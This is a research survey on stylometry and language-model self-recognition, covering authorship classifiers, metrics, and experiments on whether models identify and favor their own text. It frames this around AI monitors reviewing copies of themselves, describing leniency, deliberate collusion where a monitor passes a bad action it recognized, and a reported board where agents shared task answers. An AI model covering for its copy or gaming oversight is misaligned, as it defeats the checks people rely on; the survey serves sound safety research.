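# Stylometry for measuring and limiting self-recognition in language models

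## Self-recognition, authorship analysis and collusion between models

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to infer who wrote a text. Literary scholars have used it on disputed plays and forensic linguists on anonymous documents. Researchers now apply it to text from language models, where they also ask whether a model can pick out its own text from among others and whether it then judges that text more favorably. These questions rarely come up with human authors. They matter for language models because developers use them to grade and check model output, and the model doing the checking is often the one that wrote the text.

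Suppose a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) fixes a bug, but the fix also opens a security hole. A second copy of the same model must approve or block the change before it goes into the product. The second copy has no memory of writing the fix, but it has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Given the same bug, it would probably have chosen similar variable names, written similar comments and perhaps taken the same bad shortcut. If it lets more bad changes through because the first copy wrote them, the review is a weaker check than the company thinks.

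Much of this arrangement already exists. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a separate agent, in place of the user, approves or denies the coding agent's riskier requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that AI agents review nearly every code change at the company, though a person still gives the approval. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, recreated nearly the whole case experimentally. They planted comments in software repositories that led models to write insecure changes, then asked the same models whether each change should be merged.

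### Judges, monitors and a model's own text

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, a practice many papers call "LLM-as-a-judge". *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) lists its main uses as running benchmarks, supplying the reward signal that trains other models, and guiding the extra computation a system does while working on an answer. A monitor is a model that watches what another model does and flags or blocks dangerous actions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one that reads the sessions of OpenAI's coding agents after they end and passes suspicious cases to people. A judge's errors distort rankings or training signals, while a monitor's errors let harmful actions go ahead or go unnoticed.

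Untrusted monitoring uses a capable model that might itself be misaligned, with aims its developers did not intend, to check another model's actions. It is appealing because a weaker, safer monitor may not understand what a stronger model is doing. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) studies the simplest version, in which a second copy of the deployed model monitors the first.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from text by other models or people. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use the term in what they call a prosaic sense, without supposing that a model has any notion of itself. Calling the output the model's "own" is only approximate, because the model receives one prompt as author and another as judge and, as Mahbub and Feng point out, does not behave in exactly the same way in both roles.

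Recognition can be explicit or implicit. Explicit recognition is a model's answer when asked who wrote a text. Implicit recognition shows only in the model's probabilities, internal activity or verdicts. The two can disagree, and Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found evidence in *From Simulation to Enaction* that they use different mechanisms inside the model.

Their work also relies on the difference between two stages of a model's training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text whose content it cannot affect. In post-training, developers train it further to answer as an assistant, using example answers, human ratings or automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Pretraining does not reward a model for recognizing its own text, whereas an assistant constantly continues text it has just written.

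Text is on-policy if the model generated it in the current setting and off-policy if someone inserted it from elsewhere. When testing monitors, it is much easier to show them all the same fixed set of off-policy bad actions than to wait for each to produce its own, but a monitor that does well on the fixed set may do worse on its own actions.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output, which is not a fault in itself. If a judge picks its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, and its answer was better in exactly those 70, it has judged perfectly. Self-preference is harmful when the judge picks an objectively worse answer of its own, which is why Mahbub and Feng used reading-comprehension questions with a known correct option. Self-attribution bias is a narrower effect that involves no rival answer. Khullar and colleagues define it as a model's tendency to rate the same action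 as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as the model's own.

### What counts as collusion

In this literature, "collusion" can have at least three meanings, and the meaning used affects both what an experiment shows and what would fix the problem.

The mildest of these is a preference for familiar text. A judge may give a higher score to text that it finds easy to predict, regardless of who wrote it. This usually favors the judge's own text, but it would equally favor another author's text that was just as easy for the judge to predict.

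In a different case, a judge scores a text higher because it has in some way registered that the text is its own. Panickssery and colleagues' definitions allow a model to prefer its own text without recognizing it. A text can also be familiar to a model without the model identifying it as its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that one model found Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence highly predictable but, when asked, put a probability near zero on having written them. Famous texts are an easy case, since a model may have learned who wrote them, but the result still rules out the simplest theory, that a model claims to have written whatever it finds predictable.

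In deliberate cooperation, the monitor identifies an action as bad but reports it as fine so that the other instance is not caught.

Mahbub and Feng's definition of collusion covers all of these. In an informal account of their experiments, they define it as an agent's "failure to adhere to its assigned role" that results from interaction with other agents, and they count harmful self-preference as an instance. One reason for defining it so broadly is that a bad change does the same damage whatever the reason it was approved. But the definition also counts a judge model as colluding when it merely favors its own phrasing.

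Other papers define collusion differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It notes that classic cases, such as firms fixing prices, are secretive and harm others, and that intent is hard to ascribe to simple systems like trading algorithms. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires that the collaboration be secret and work against the rules or aims of the system's designer, but allows for collusion without explicit malicious intent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) requires explicit or implicit communication, and classes anything agents do together without it as mere coordination. *Model Organisms of Collusion* counts a monitor as colluding if it recognizes a misbehavior and reports it as acceptable, even without a signal from the monitored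 model.

Defining collusion to require communication seems to be a mistake for copies of one model, because they can act in step through having the same weights. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the general point that the decisions of AI agents can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages. A monitor that passes a bad action is colluding, rather than merely biased, only if it identified the action as bad before passing it.

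The word "collusion" is most useful when it means only deliberate cooperation between model instances against the role that people gave one of them. Anything short of that is leniency. The distinction affects what a lenient monitor is evidence of. Khullar and colleagues found that monitors judged their own actions leniently in models they think are very unlikely to be scheming (secretly pursuing aims of their own). They conclude that leniency is not decisive evidence of scheming, and that a model that isn't scheming may still be lenient. The remedies also differ. Rewording a text might well remove a bias toward familiar phrasing, but it would do little about a monitor that intends to cover for its copy and has some other reason to think it is watching one.

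The narrow sense of collusion is hard to apply because it is difficult to establish from outputs alone that cooperation was deliberate. Instances do cooperate outside the laboratory. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026, documents roughly 18,000 posts in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the public internet to share answers to their tasks. The investigators call this collusion because the agents gained an advantage that their developers did not intend. But these agents were cooperating on similar tasks, which is little evidence of whether a model assigned to monitor a copy of itself would abandon that role to help the copy.

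### The chain behind the worry

For style to corrupt a check, four things have to hold:

1. The text carries a signal of the model that wrote it.
2. The judging model detects that signal.
3. Detecting it changes the verdict.
4. The change in the verdict matters for safety.

Ordinary stylometry can test whether a text carries a signal of its author. Authorship attribution means choosing the author from a set of candidates, while verification means deciding whether one given author wrote the text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) applied attribution to models by giving several of them the same prompts and training a separate classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. When such a classifier succeeds, the text contains information about its source, but a language model reading the text does not necessarily use that information.

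Showing that a model can detect its own text requires testing that model, and the direct method is to ask it. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked each of ten models whether pieces of text, drawn from a pool the ten had written, were its own. A "no" may mean that the model cannot tell, or only that its training discourages it from claiming authorship. Measurements inside the model, or on its output probabilities, avoid this ambiguity. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared how confidently a model predicts what comes next after its own text and after another model's. However, a difference in confidence may reflect only that the text is familiar, even if the model does not recognize it as its own.

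The effect of recognition on the judge's verdict is the hardest to isolate, because a strong model often does write the better answer, and any model tends to agree with the answer it would have given. An experiment therefore has to change recognition without changing the content, and researchers have found several imperfect ways to do this. Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognize their own summaries better and found that self-preference rose as recognition improved, though such training could change other things too. Mahbub and Feng reworded the judge's own answer, which risked making it worse. Khullar and colleagues moved the same action from the user's part of the conversation to the model's.

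To measure effects on safety, a study needs cases with a known right answer or plainly risky actions, and a verdict that affects what happens next. For example, if a monitor blocks every action it rates 7 or higher out of 10 for risk, a bias that lowers ratings by one point lets an action through only if it would otherwise have been rated 7. The stakes also depend on how much else relies on the check. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that several proposals for building safe AI, including some in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, assume that the systems do not cooperate with each other.

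Breaking any one link in the chain would stop this route, and disguising a text's style targets the first link. Adversarial stylometry changes a text's style to defeat attribution, by obfuscation, imitation or translation. Style normalization rewrites all the texts in one common style so that style no longer distinguishes their authors. Neither is sure to work on a model judge. In Mahbub and Feng's trials, small edits reduced self-preference, but fuller rewriting brought it back. The chain also leaves out some dangers. A model can favor familiar text without detecting who wrote it, and a monitor might use cues other than style to tell that it is watching a copy of itself.

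### How researchers score recognition

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, has to be compared with a baseline, the score that guessing would get. Panickssery and colleagues used two formats. In the first, the model sees a pair of texts and says which is its own, so random guessing scores 50%. Models often favor an option because of its position, so the researchers asked twice with the order swapped. In the second, the model sees a single text and answers yes or no, and the baseline depends on the mix of texts. In the pool that Bai and colleagues built, ten models had each written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always said "no" would be right 90% of the time without recognizing any of its own texts.

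Take 100 texts in that proportion, and a model that answers as follows:

| | Model says "mine" | Model says "not mine" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 texts it wrote | 6 | 4 |
| 90 texts by others | 9 | 81 |

The model's accuracy is 87%, lower than that of a model that always answers "no", although it can clearly distinguish its own texts from others to some extent. The hit rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of its own texts that it labels as its own, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of other authors' texts that it labels as its own, here 9 of 90, or 10%. If the two rates were equal, the model would be doing no better than guessing.

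F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of its claims that are correct, here 6 of 15, or 40%. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.48. Always saying "no" earns an F1 of 0. Always saying "mine" earns 0.18 in this mix, because the hit rate is perfect and the precision only 10%. A low F1 that is still above zero can thus come from a model that claims everything.

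All of these measures depend on where the model draws the line between yes and no, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is calculated from scores, such as the probability the model assigns to "mine", and equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two of the model's own texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two by others score 0.7 and 0.2. The model's own text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that almost never claims a text can still have a high AUROC, as long as it scores its own texts slightly higher than others. AUROC also suits monitors. Khullar and colleagues use it to measure how well a model's ratings separate code changes that pass their tests from changes that fail.

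The remaining measures describe how well a model predicts a text. Surprise measures how unlikely each token was under the model's predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the token's probability, in units called nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the whole text. If a two-token text has probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, the average surprise is 1.39 nats and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

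Entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token before it sees it. With p for the probability of each possible token,

H = −Σ p ln p.

An even split of probability between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a split of 99 to 1 has 0.06. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before the next token appears, while surprise measures how improbable that token was, so a very surprising token can follow a prediction with very low entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey take lower entropy on a model's own text as a sign of implicit recognition. Memorized text also lowers entropy, so this sign is informative only in comparison with the model's entropy on text that other models wrote in answer to the same prompts.

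## Trained classifiers that tell which model wrote a text

A judge can recognize its own text by style only if models differ in style. Trained classifiers can test for such differences without a judge. Researchers score the classifiers on answers left out of the training data, and the models all answer the same prompts so that the topic does not reveal the source. Scores are often above 95%, but they depend considerably on how similar the models are and how much freedom the task gives them.

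### Features and how a classifier uses them

A classifier needs text converted into numerical measurements, called features. One long-established set of features is the counts of function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which hold a sentence together and carry little of its topic. Researchers usually count these words because writers choose them unconsciously, which makes them hard to manipulate (Mikros, 2025, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*). That reason is about people and may not apply to models. But function words also appear in nearly every text, whatever its subject, so even a page or two yields usable counts.

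An n-gram is a run of n consecutive items. Word n-grams capture stock phrases like "based on the", while character n-grams capture word endings, spelling and punctuation habits. To measure syntax, a program labels each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of labels, so "the old house" and "a red car" count as the same sequence. Punctuation and readability features include semicolons per thousand words, average sentence length and average word length. Formatting features count headings, bullet points and bold text. To represent meaning, researchers use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar numbers.

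The families overlap, since embeddings can also pick up layout, which in principle they should ignore. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) stripped formatting, capitals and punctuation from model answers and trimmed the words at each end, and a classifier that used only embeddings dropped from 66% to 51%.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, learns one weight per feature for each candidate model. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results for each model and turns the totals into probabilities. If one model writes "certainly" far more often than the others, training gives that word a large positive weight for that model. Researchers usually convert word counts to TF-IDF values, which scale down the frequencies of words that appear in many of the texts. The alternative is to fine-tune a neural network, which means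 training an existing network further on labelled texts. This removes the need to choose features and usually improves accuracy, but makes it harder to tell which features the network uses.

Researchers can test one family of features by deleting the others from the text. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for eight novelists in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. They trained a small language model on each novelist's books and assigned each held-out book to the model that predicted it best, which gave the right author every time. The models still reliably learned the patterns of six novelists when the function words were blanked out, five when only the function words were left, and three when only parts of speech were left. Content words and function words both seem to carry an author's style, and parts of speech alone seem to carry less of it, at least for this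 method and these writers.

### Burrows's Delta with three words

The literary scholar John Burrows published Delta, a measure of stylistic distance, in 2002. It uses only arithmetic on word counts to judge who wrote a text. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) still ranks it among the most influential and widely applied measures in stylometry.

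Suppose an unsigned answer of 2,000 words came from either model A or model B. It contains "the" 108 times, "and" 52 times and "here" 3 times, so the relative frequencies of these words are 54, 26 and 1.5 per thousand words. These numbers, like all those in this example, are illustrative, and a real analysis would count a hundred or more different words. The analyst calculates the same frequencies in known texts by each model, then uses a wider collection of texts to find each word's mean frequency and its standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the frequency usually varies.

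| Word | Mean (SD) in the collection | Unsigned text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 (5) | 54 | 55 | 45 |
| and | 28 (4) | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| here | 2 (1) | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

A z-score expresses each frequency as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean:

z = (frequency − mean) / SD.

For "the" in the unsigned text, this is (54 − 50) / 5 = 0.8. Delta is then the mean absolute difference between the text's z-scores and a candidate's, over n words:

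Delta = (1/n) Σ |z(text) − z(candidate)|.

| Word | z, unsigned text | z, model A | z, model B | Difference from A | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| and | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| here | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| **Delta** | | | | **0.57** | **1.43** |

The text is closer to model A, even though its use of "and" is closer to model B's. The z-scores keep the most common word from dominating the comparison. The text's raw frequencies differ from model B's by 9 for "the" and only 2 for "here", but the difference for "here" is slightly more unusual. Mikros reports that later researchers attributed the success of Delta-like measures mainly to a different step, vector normalization, which scales each text's vector of scores to the same length. They proposed that an author's mark is the overall pattern of scores above and below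 the norm, rather than the size of any single deviation. Delta always produces a nearest candidate, even if a third model wrote the text.

The method works on current models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts. They then computed Delta from 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. In all three genres, every model in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families was closest to another model from its own developer. Two random halves of a single model's output were about 0.2 apart, which gives a floor for interpreting the other distances.

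### Five chat models, 10,000 texts each

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* classified texts with a fine-tuned neural network rather than word counts. Its main test covered five chat models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained the classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

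Classifiers were 96.3% accurate at telling which of four smaller open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) wrote a text, against 25% by chance. Accuracy was 87.3% for the base versions, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. So models already differ after pretraining. Post-training probably makes them differ more, but the base models wrote from different prompts, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A classifier trained on one collection of prompts also scored at least 88% on three others, so it had learned more than the quirks of its training prompts.

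Closely related models are harder to separate. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% by chance. The classifier did worst at telling apart texts that the same model wrote under different sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token. Its accuracy did not exceed 60% on any pair of settings, where guessing gives 50%. Changing those settings would therefore do little to hide a copy from its monitor.

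To find where the signal lies, the researchers took parts of the text away and trained a classifier on what was left.

| What the classifier received | Five chat models | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Text without special characters | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Formatting alone | 73.1% | 77.7% |
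| Single words and word pairs (logistic regression) | 85.5% | 83.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Much of the signal evidently lies in which words a model uses, since scrambling their order lowered the chat-model classifier's accuracy by only about six points. Shuffling the letters left the classifier little to work with, because letter frequencies are nearly identical across models. More surprisingly, the classifier was still right almost three times in four when the researchers replaced all the wording with a placeholder and kept only the headings, lists, bold text and similar marks. These signals overlap, since a model that often uses numbered lists can be recognized by its numerals as well as its layout.

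Many of the distinguishing phrases are openers and connectives. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude wrote "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four models, which is the kind of difference Delta measures.

Asking the models to write differently did little to hide which model wrote a text. The classifier still scored 93.0% when the researchers told the four open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type.

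### What a retrained classifier finds after rewriting

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* then had another model, such as GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers. Accuracy in telling the five chat models apart was 91.4% on paraphrased answers, 91.8% on answers translated into Chinese and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries.

The researchers trained these classifiers on the paraphrased text, so the results do not show that paraphrasing barely hides an author. Each classifier had thousands of labelled examples of paraphrased answers, such as Claude's or Grok's, and could learn whatever traces of the original model remained. A model judge normally gets no such training, and a trace that a retrained classifier can find may have no effect on it. The figures therefore probably overstate how well an ordinary judge would recognize its own answers after paraphrasing. They would be relevant to a judge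 trained on paraphrases of its own text.

The paper's explanation is that meaning identifies a model more than exact word choice does. This may overstate the role of meaning, because a paraphrase can also keep the original's length, order of points and some of its layout, and a classifier could use any of these without relying on meaning. Summarizing removes more of these features than paraphrasing does, and it lowered the classifier's score by 39 points.

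### Newer models and different tasks

Modarres and colleagues come closest to a replication on newer models. They gave 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and trained a separate logistic regression classifier on each group of features. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. In the table, "surface removed" means they trimmed both ends of the answer and deleted formatting, capitals, punctuation and symbols.

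| Features | Original | Surface removed | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, surface removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation, repetition | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Vocabulary statistics and parts of speech | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Word and character n-grams | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All of these together | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

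Word choice again carries the most signal, and layout is the easiest to remove. Paraphrasing and surface removal together reduced the combined classifier's accuracy from 81% to 56%, still more than four times the chance rate. Some of the signal carries over between languages. A classifier trained on English answers, with n-grams excluded, correctly attributed 39% of Chinese answers.

The gap between the 97% accuracy for the 2024 chat models and the newer study's starting accuracy of 81% is only weak evidence that models have grown more alike, because the newer study had more candidates, a simpler classifier and only about 640 training answers per model instead of 10,000. The two studies agree where their tests are more similar. For example, both found related models hard to tell apart. Accuracy was 61% to 72% for pairs of related Llama models, where guessing gives 50%, and the sizes of Qwen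 were similarly difficult to distinguish.

Accuracy varied greatly with the kind of task. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which they had divided by task. It identified the model correctly for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, 88% of creative texts and 85% of explanations, but for only 36% of rewrites of a given text and 39% of texts that combined given sources. The researchers explain the low scores by saying that the last two tasks fix most of the content and leave less room for a model's own style. Another possible reason is that the training prompts contained few tasks of this kind. Each figure is based on only 40 prompts.

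A classifier's success rate on open-ended chat may overstate how much the texts in some judging experiments reveal about which model wrote them. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, tested self-recognition on summaries, where the source article determines much of what a model can write.

### Short texts

A classifier needs less text when the beginning is intact, because chatbots open their answers in characteristic ways. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* reports about 50% accuracy on the chat models from the first token of an answer alone. Accuracy rose with more text up to about 256 tokens, then began to level off.

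Short texts are much harder to attribute to a model without openings such as "Certainly!". Modarres and colleagues cut 50-word excerpts from answers they had paraphrased and stripped of surface cues. Accuracy was about 22% for excerpts from the start or middle and 27% for excerpts from the end, compared with about 50% for the whole answer. Deleting an opening is easy and may remove most of the signal from a short text that looks highly identifiable.

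Przystalski and colleagues found that lexical and grammatical features reliably separated human from model text in short samples, according to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a paper on attributing political analyses. Telling several models apart is harder, because they tend to share the habits that distinguish them from people.

### Code

Monitors often have to check code, which leaves a model fewer choices than prose does, but classifiers can still tell which model wrote it. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, had eight models write C programs for the same 4,000 tasks. Their best classifier, a fine-tuned network, was 95.4% accurate at telling apart five models from different developers, where guessing gives 20%. It was 97.6% accurate at telling GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, which share a developer, where guessing gives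 50%.

Comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers, were the strongest cue. In one short example, GPT-4o explained its print statement in a comment, while GPT-4.1 wrote the same program without any. When the researchers removed all comments, one network's accuracy at telling the five models apart fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. So deleting comments before a monitor reads the code would remove some of the signal but leave most of it.

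These scores may overstate how accurate the classifier would be on unfamiliar tasks. The 4,000 tasks came from 300 templates with different numbers or names filled in, so each model solved each template about 13 times. The researchers removed only exact duplicates. If programs from one template appeared in both the training and test data, the classifier could have matched a test program to a near-copy by the same model.

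Studies disagree about how much a program's structure helps identify the model that wrote it. Bisztray and colleagues found that structural measures, such as counts from a program's syntax tree, changed the accuracy of their simpler classifiers by at most about 0.4 points. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) concludes that individual models leave reliable fingerprints in program structure. The difference may come from the programming language or from how each team turned structure into numbers. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found consistent differences in code by four models across four programming languages, so the basic result is not specific to C.

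*AICD Bench* (2026) argues that attributing code to a single model becomes less practical as the number of models grows, so it sets the task of identifying the model's family instead. A family-level signal could still be enough to bias a judge, which might favor a sibling model's code if it mistook that code for its own.

### Models that learn from the same text

A model's style comes partly from the text it learns from, and developers often train on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* tested how this affects style, using base versions of Llama and Gemma. After the researchers trained both on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and the classifier told those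 two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) reports that models trained on exactly the same data remain distinguishable. Differences in size, optimization settings or even the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, can be enough to tell them apart.

Stylometric comparisons of recent open models fit reports that some developers trained on rivals' outputs. When Desai and colleagues applied Delta to these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax releases were closest to a GPT model. For all but one of them, the distance to the closest model was 0.21 to 0.24, barely more than the 0.2 between two halves of one model's own output. The dense style that recent models share could also explain the resemblance, but after the researchers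 adjusted for it, the newest releases were still closest to models from the same rival developers.

In such a market, a judge that relied on style could mistake an imitator's text for its own, and so favor a model with different weights and a different developer.

### From classifiers to judges

The experiments show that texts carry a signal of which model wrote them, but they cannot show that any model uses it. A classifier has labelled texts by every candidate and a fixed list to choose from, which a judge lacks. With only ten training samples, the classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* scored 40.3% on the four open models, compared with 96.3% after full training. However, a judge might have learned its own habits in training and need no examples.

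Results from Desai and colleagues hint that language models respond to style. They asked several models to name the source of each text, without giving them a list of candidates, and compared the answers with Delta. For writers outside the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the closer a writer was to Claude relative to GPT, as measured by Delta, the more of its texts the models attributed to Claude. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The models may have relied on the words and punctuation that Delta counts, or on something else that varies with them. Even if Claude can name itself as the likely author of a text, it might not judge that text any differently.

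## Asking models whether they wrote a text

The most direct way to test whether a model can recognize its own writing is to ask it, but researchers who have done so have reached different conclusions. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. A year later Bai and colleagues tested ten newer models and found what they call a consistent failure at self-recognition. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) still describes the question as contested, although it says that trained classifiers are highly accurate. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how the researchers asked the question.

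### Formats of the question

| Format | What the model gets | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Single text | One text and a yes-or-no question | Depends on how many of the texts are its own |
| Pair | Its own text and another author's, written for the same prompt | 50% |
| Several texts | Its own text among three or more | 33% for three, 20% for five |
| List of names | One text and the names of the possible authors | 25% for four names, 10% for ten |
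| Labeled examples | Texts marked by author, followed by one of the tasks above | The same as for that task |

The text's position in the conversation can vary too. A researcher can paste it into the user's message or present it as one of the model's earlier replies.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these formats on the same material. The researchers tested up to 21 models from seven developers on summaries, chat answers, replies to sensitive questions and code. They gave every model both pairs and single texts in the user's message, and for 13 models they also put pairs and single texts in the place of earlier replies. For single texts, they told the model that half the texts were its own. They averaged its accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on other models' texts, so a model that always gave the same answer scored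 50%.

### Why pairs are easier than single texts

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, proposed a simple mathematical model of the task. In it, a language model gives each text a score for how much it resembles its own writing. The scores have a mean of 0 for other authors' texts and X for its own, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. X measures how well the language model can recognize its writing, and an X of 0 means it is guessing.

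With a pair, the model only has to pick the text with the higher score. The chance that it is right is

P(correct) = Φ(X / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If X is 1, the model is right 76% of the time. The same X gives 49% when the model must find its own text among five, where guessing gives 20%. Davidson and colleagues used this relation to put their results for two, three and five texts on one scale.

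With a single text, the model needs a cut-off above which it answers "yes". The best cut-off for an even mix of texts is 0.5, halfway between the two averages, and it gives 69% accuracy. A cautious model that answers "yes" only above 2 does so for 16% of its own texts and 2% of the others, so its average accuracy is 57%. A model can therefore score 76% on pairs and 57% on single texts with the same ability. Seeing one text instead of two accounts for 7 points of that gap, and the cautious cut-off accounts for the other 12.

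St. Amand and colleagues found a gap of this kind. To remove the effect of one model writing better than another, they used ratings from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They fitted accuracy to the difference in ratings and estimated each model's accuracy against another model with the same rating.

| Model | Pair, user's message | Single text, user's message | Pair, earlier replies | Single text, earlier reply |
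|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% | 72% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 53% | 69% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 52% | 49% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of all models tested in that format | 60% | 54% | 60% | 52% |

Qwen's results are the most striking. It appeared to recognize its own writing well when tested on pairs, but not at all when tested on single texts. GPT-4.1 was an exception because it did better on single texts, and the researchers found no clear reason for this. Only the two Claude models in the table did better on pairs when the texts appeared as their own earlier replies.

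The researchers argue that models do better on pairs because they have more evidence. A model that sees two answers to one prompt has about twice as much text and can compare the two to find what distinguishes them. That seems right, but the model's cut-off for answering "yes" probably matters too. Averaging the scores for the two kinds of text stops a model from gaining by always answering "no", but a model that almost always answers "no" will still score close to 50%, however well it can tell the texts apart.

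### Choosing the better text

A model can also score well on pairs of texts without recognizing its own, by claiming whichever is better. Davidson and colleagues found evidence of this in 2024, using a test modeled on bank security questions. They asked each of ten models to write questions whose answers would help it tell a copy of itself from a different model. Many of the questions had no correct answer, such as one that asked for an invented entity with three attributes. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without knowing their purpose. After removing answers that named a model or its developer, the researchers asked each model to pick its own answer from two, three or five.

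Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that could not tell the two answers apart would have scored 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently could distinguish them but usually chose the wrong one. The ten models roughly agreed on which models' answers to claim as their own, and ranking models by how often their answers were claimed gave an order similar to public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as an outlier. The models showed much the same pattern when asked which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. They did no better on questions they had written themselves.

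Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training is responsible. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, so a model may treat the best answer it sees as the one it would have given. If different developers use raters with similar tastes, the developers' models will agree about which answer is best. This is a conjecture, and the researchers had no objective measure of answer quality.

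St. Amand and colleagues found that newer models also tend to claim the text they think is better. When models compared pairs of texts, the rate at which they claimed their own text closely tracked the rate at which they called it better, with an R² (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for) of 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the kind of task. Quality was not the whole explanation, because against rivals with equal Arena ratings, estimated accuracy on pairs was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above it for 17. But Arena ratings are only a rough guide to quality on a particular task, and the researchers did not control for the length or correctness of the answers, so some of the remaining accuracy may not come from recognition either.

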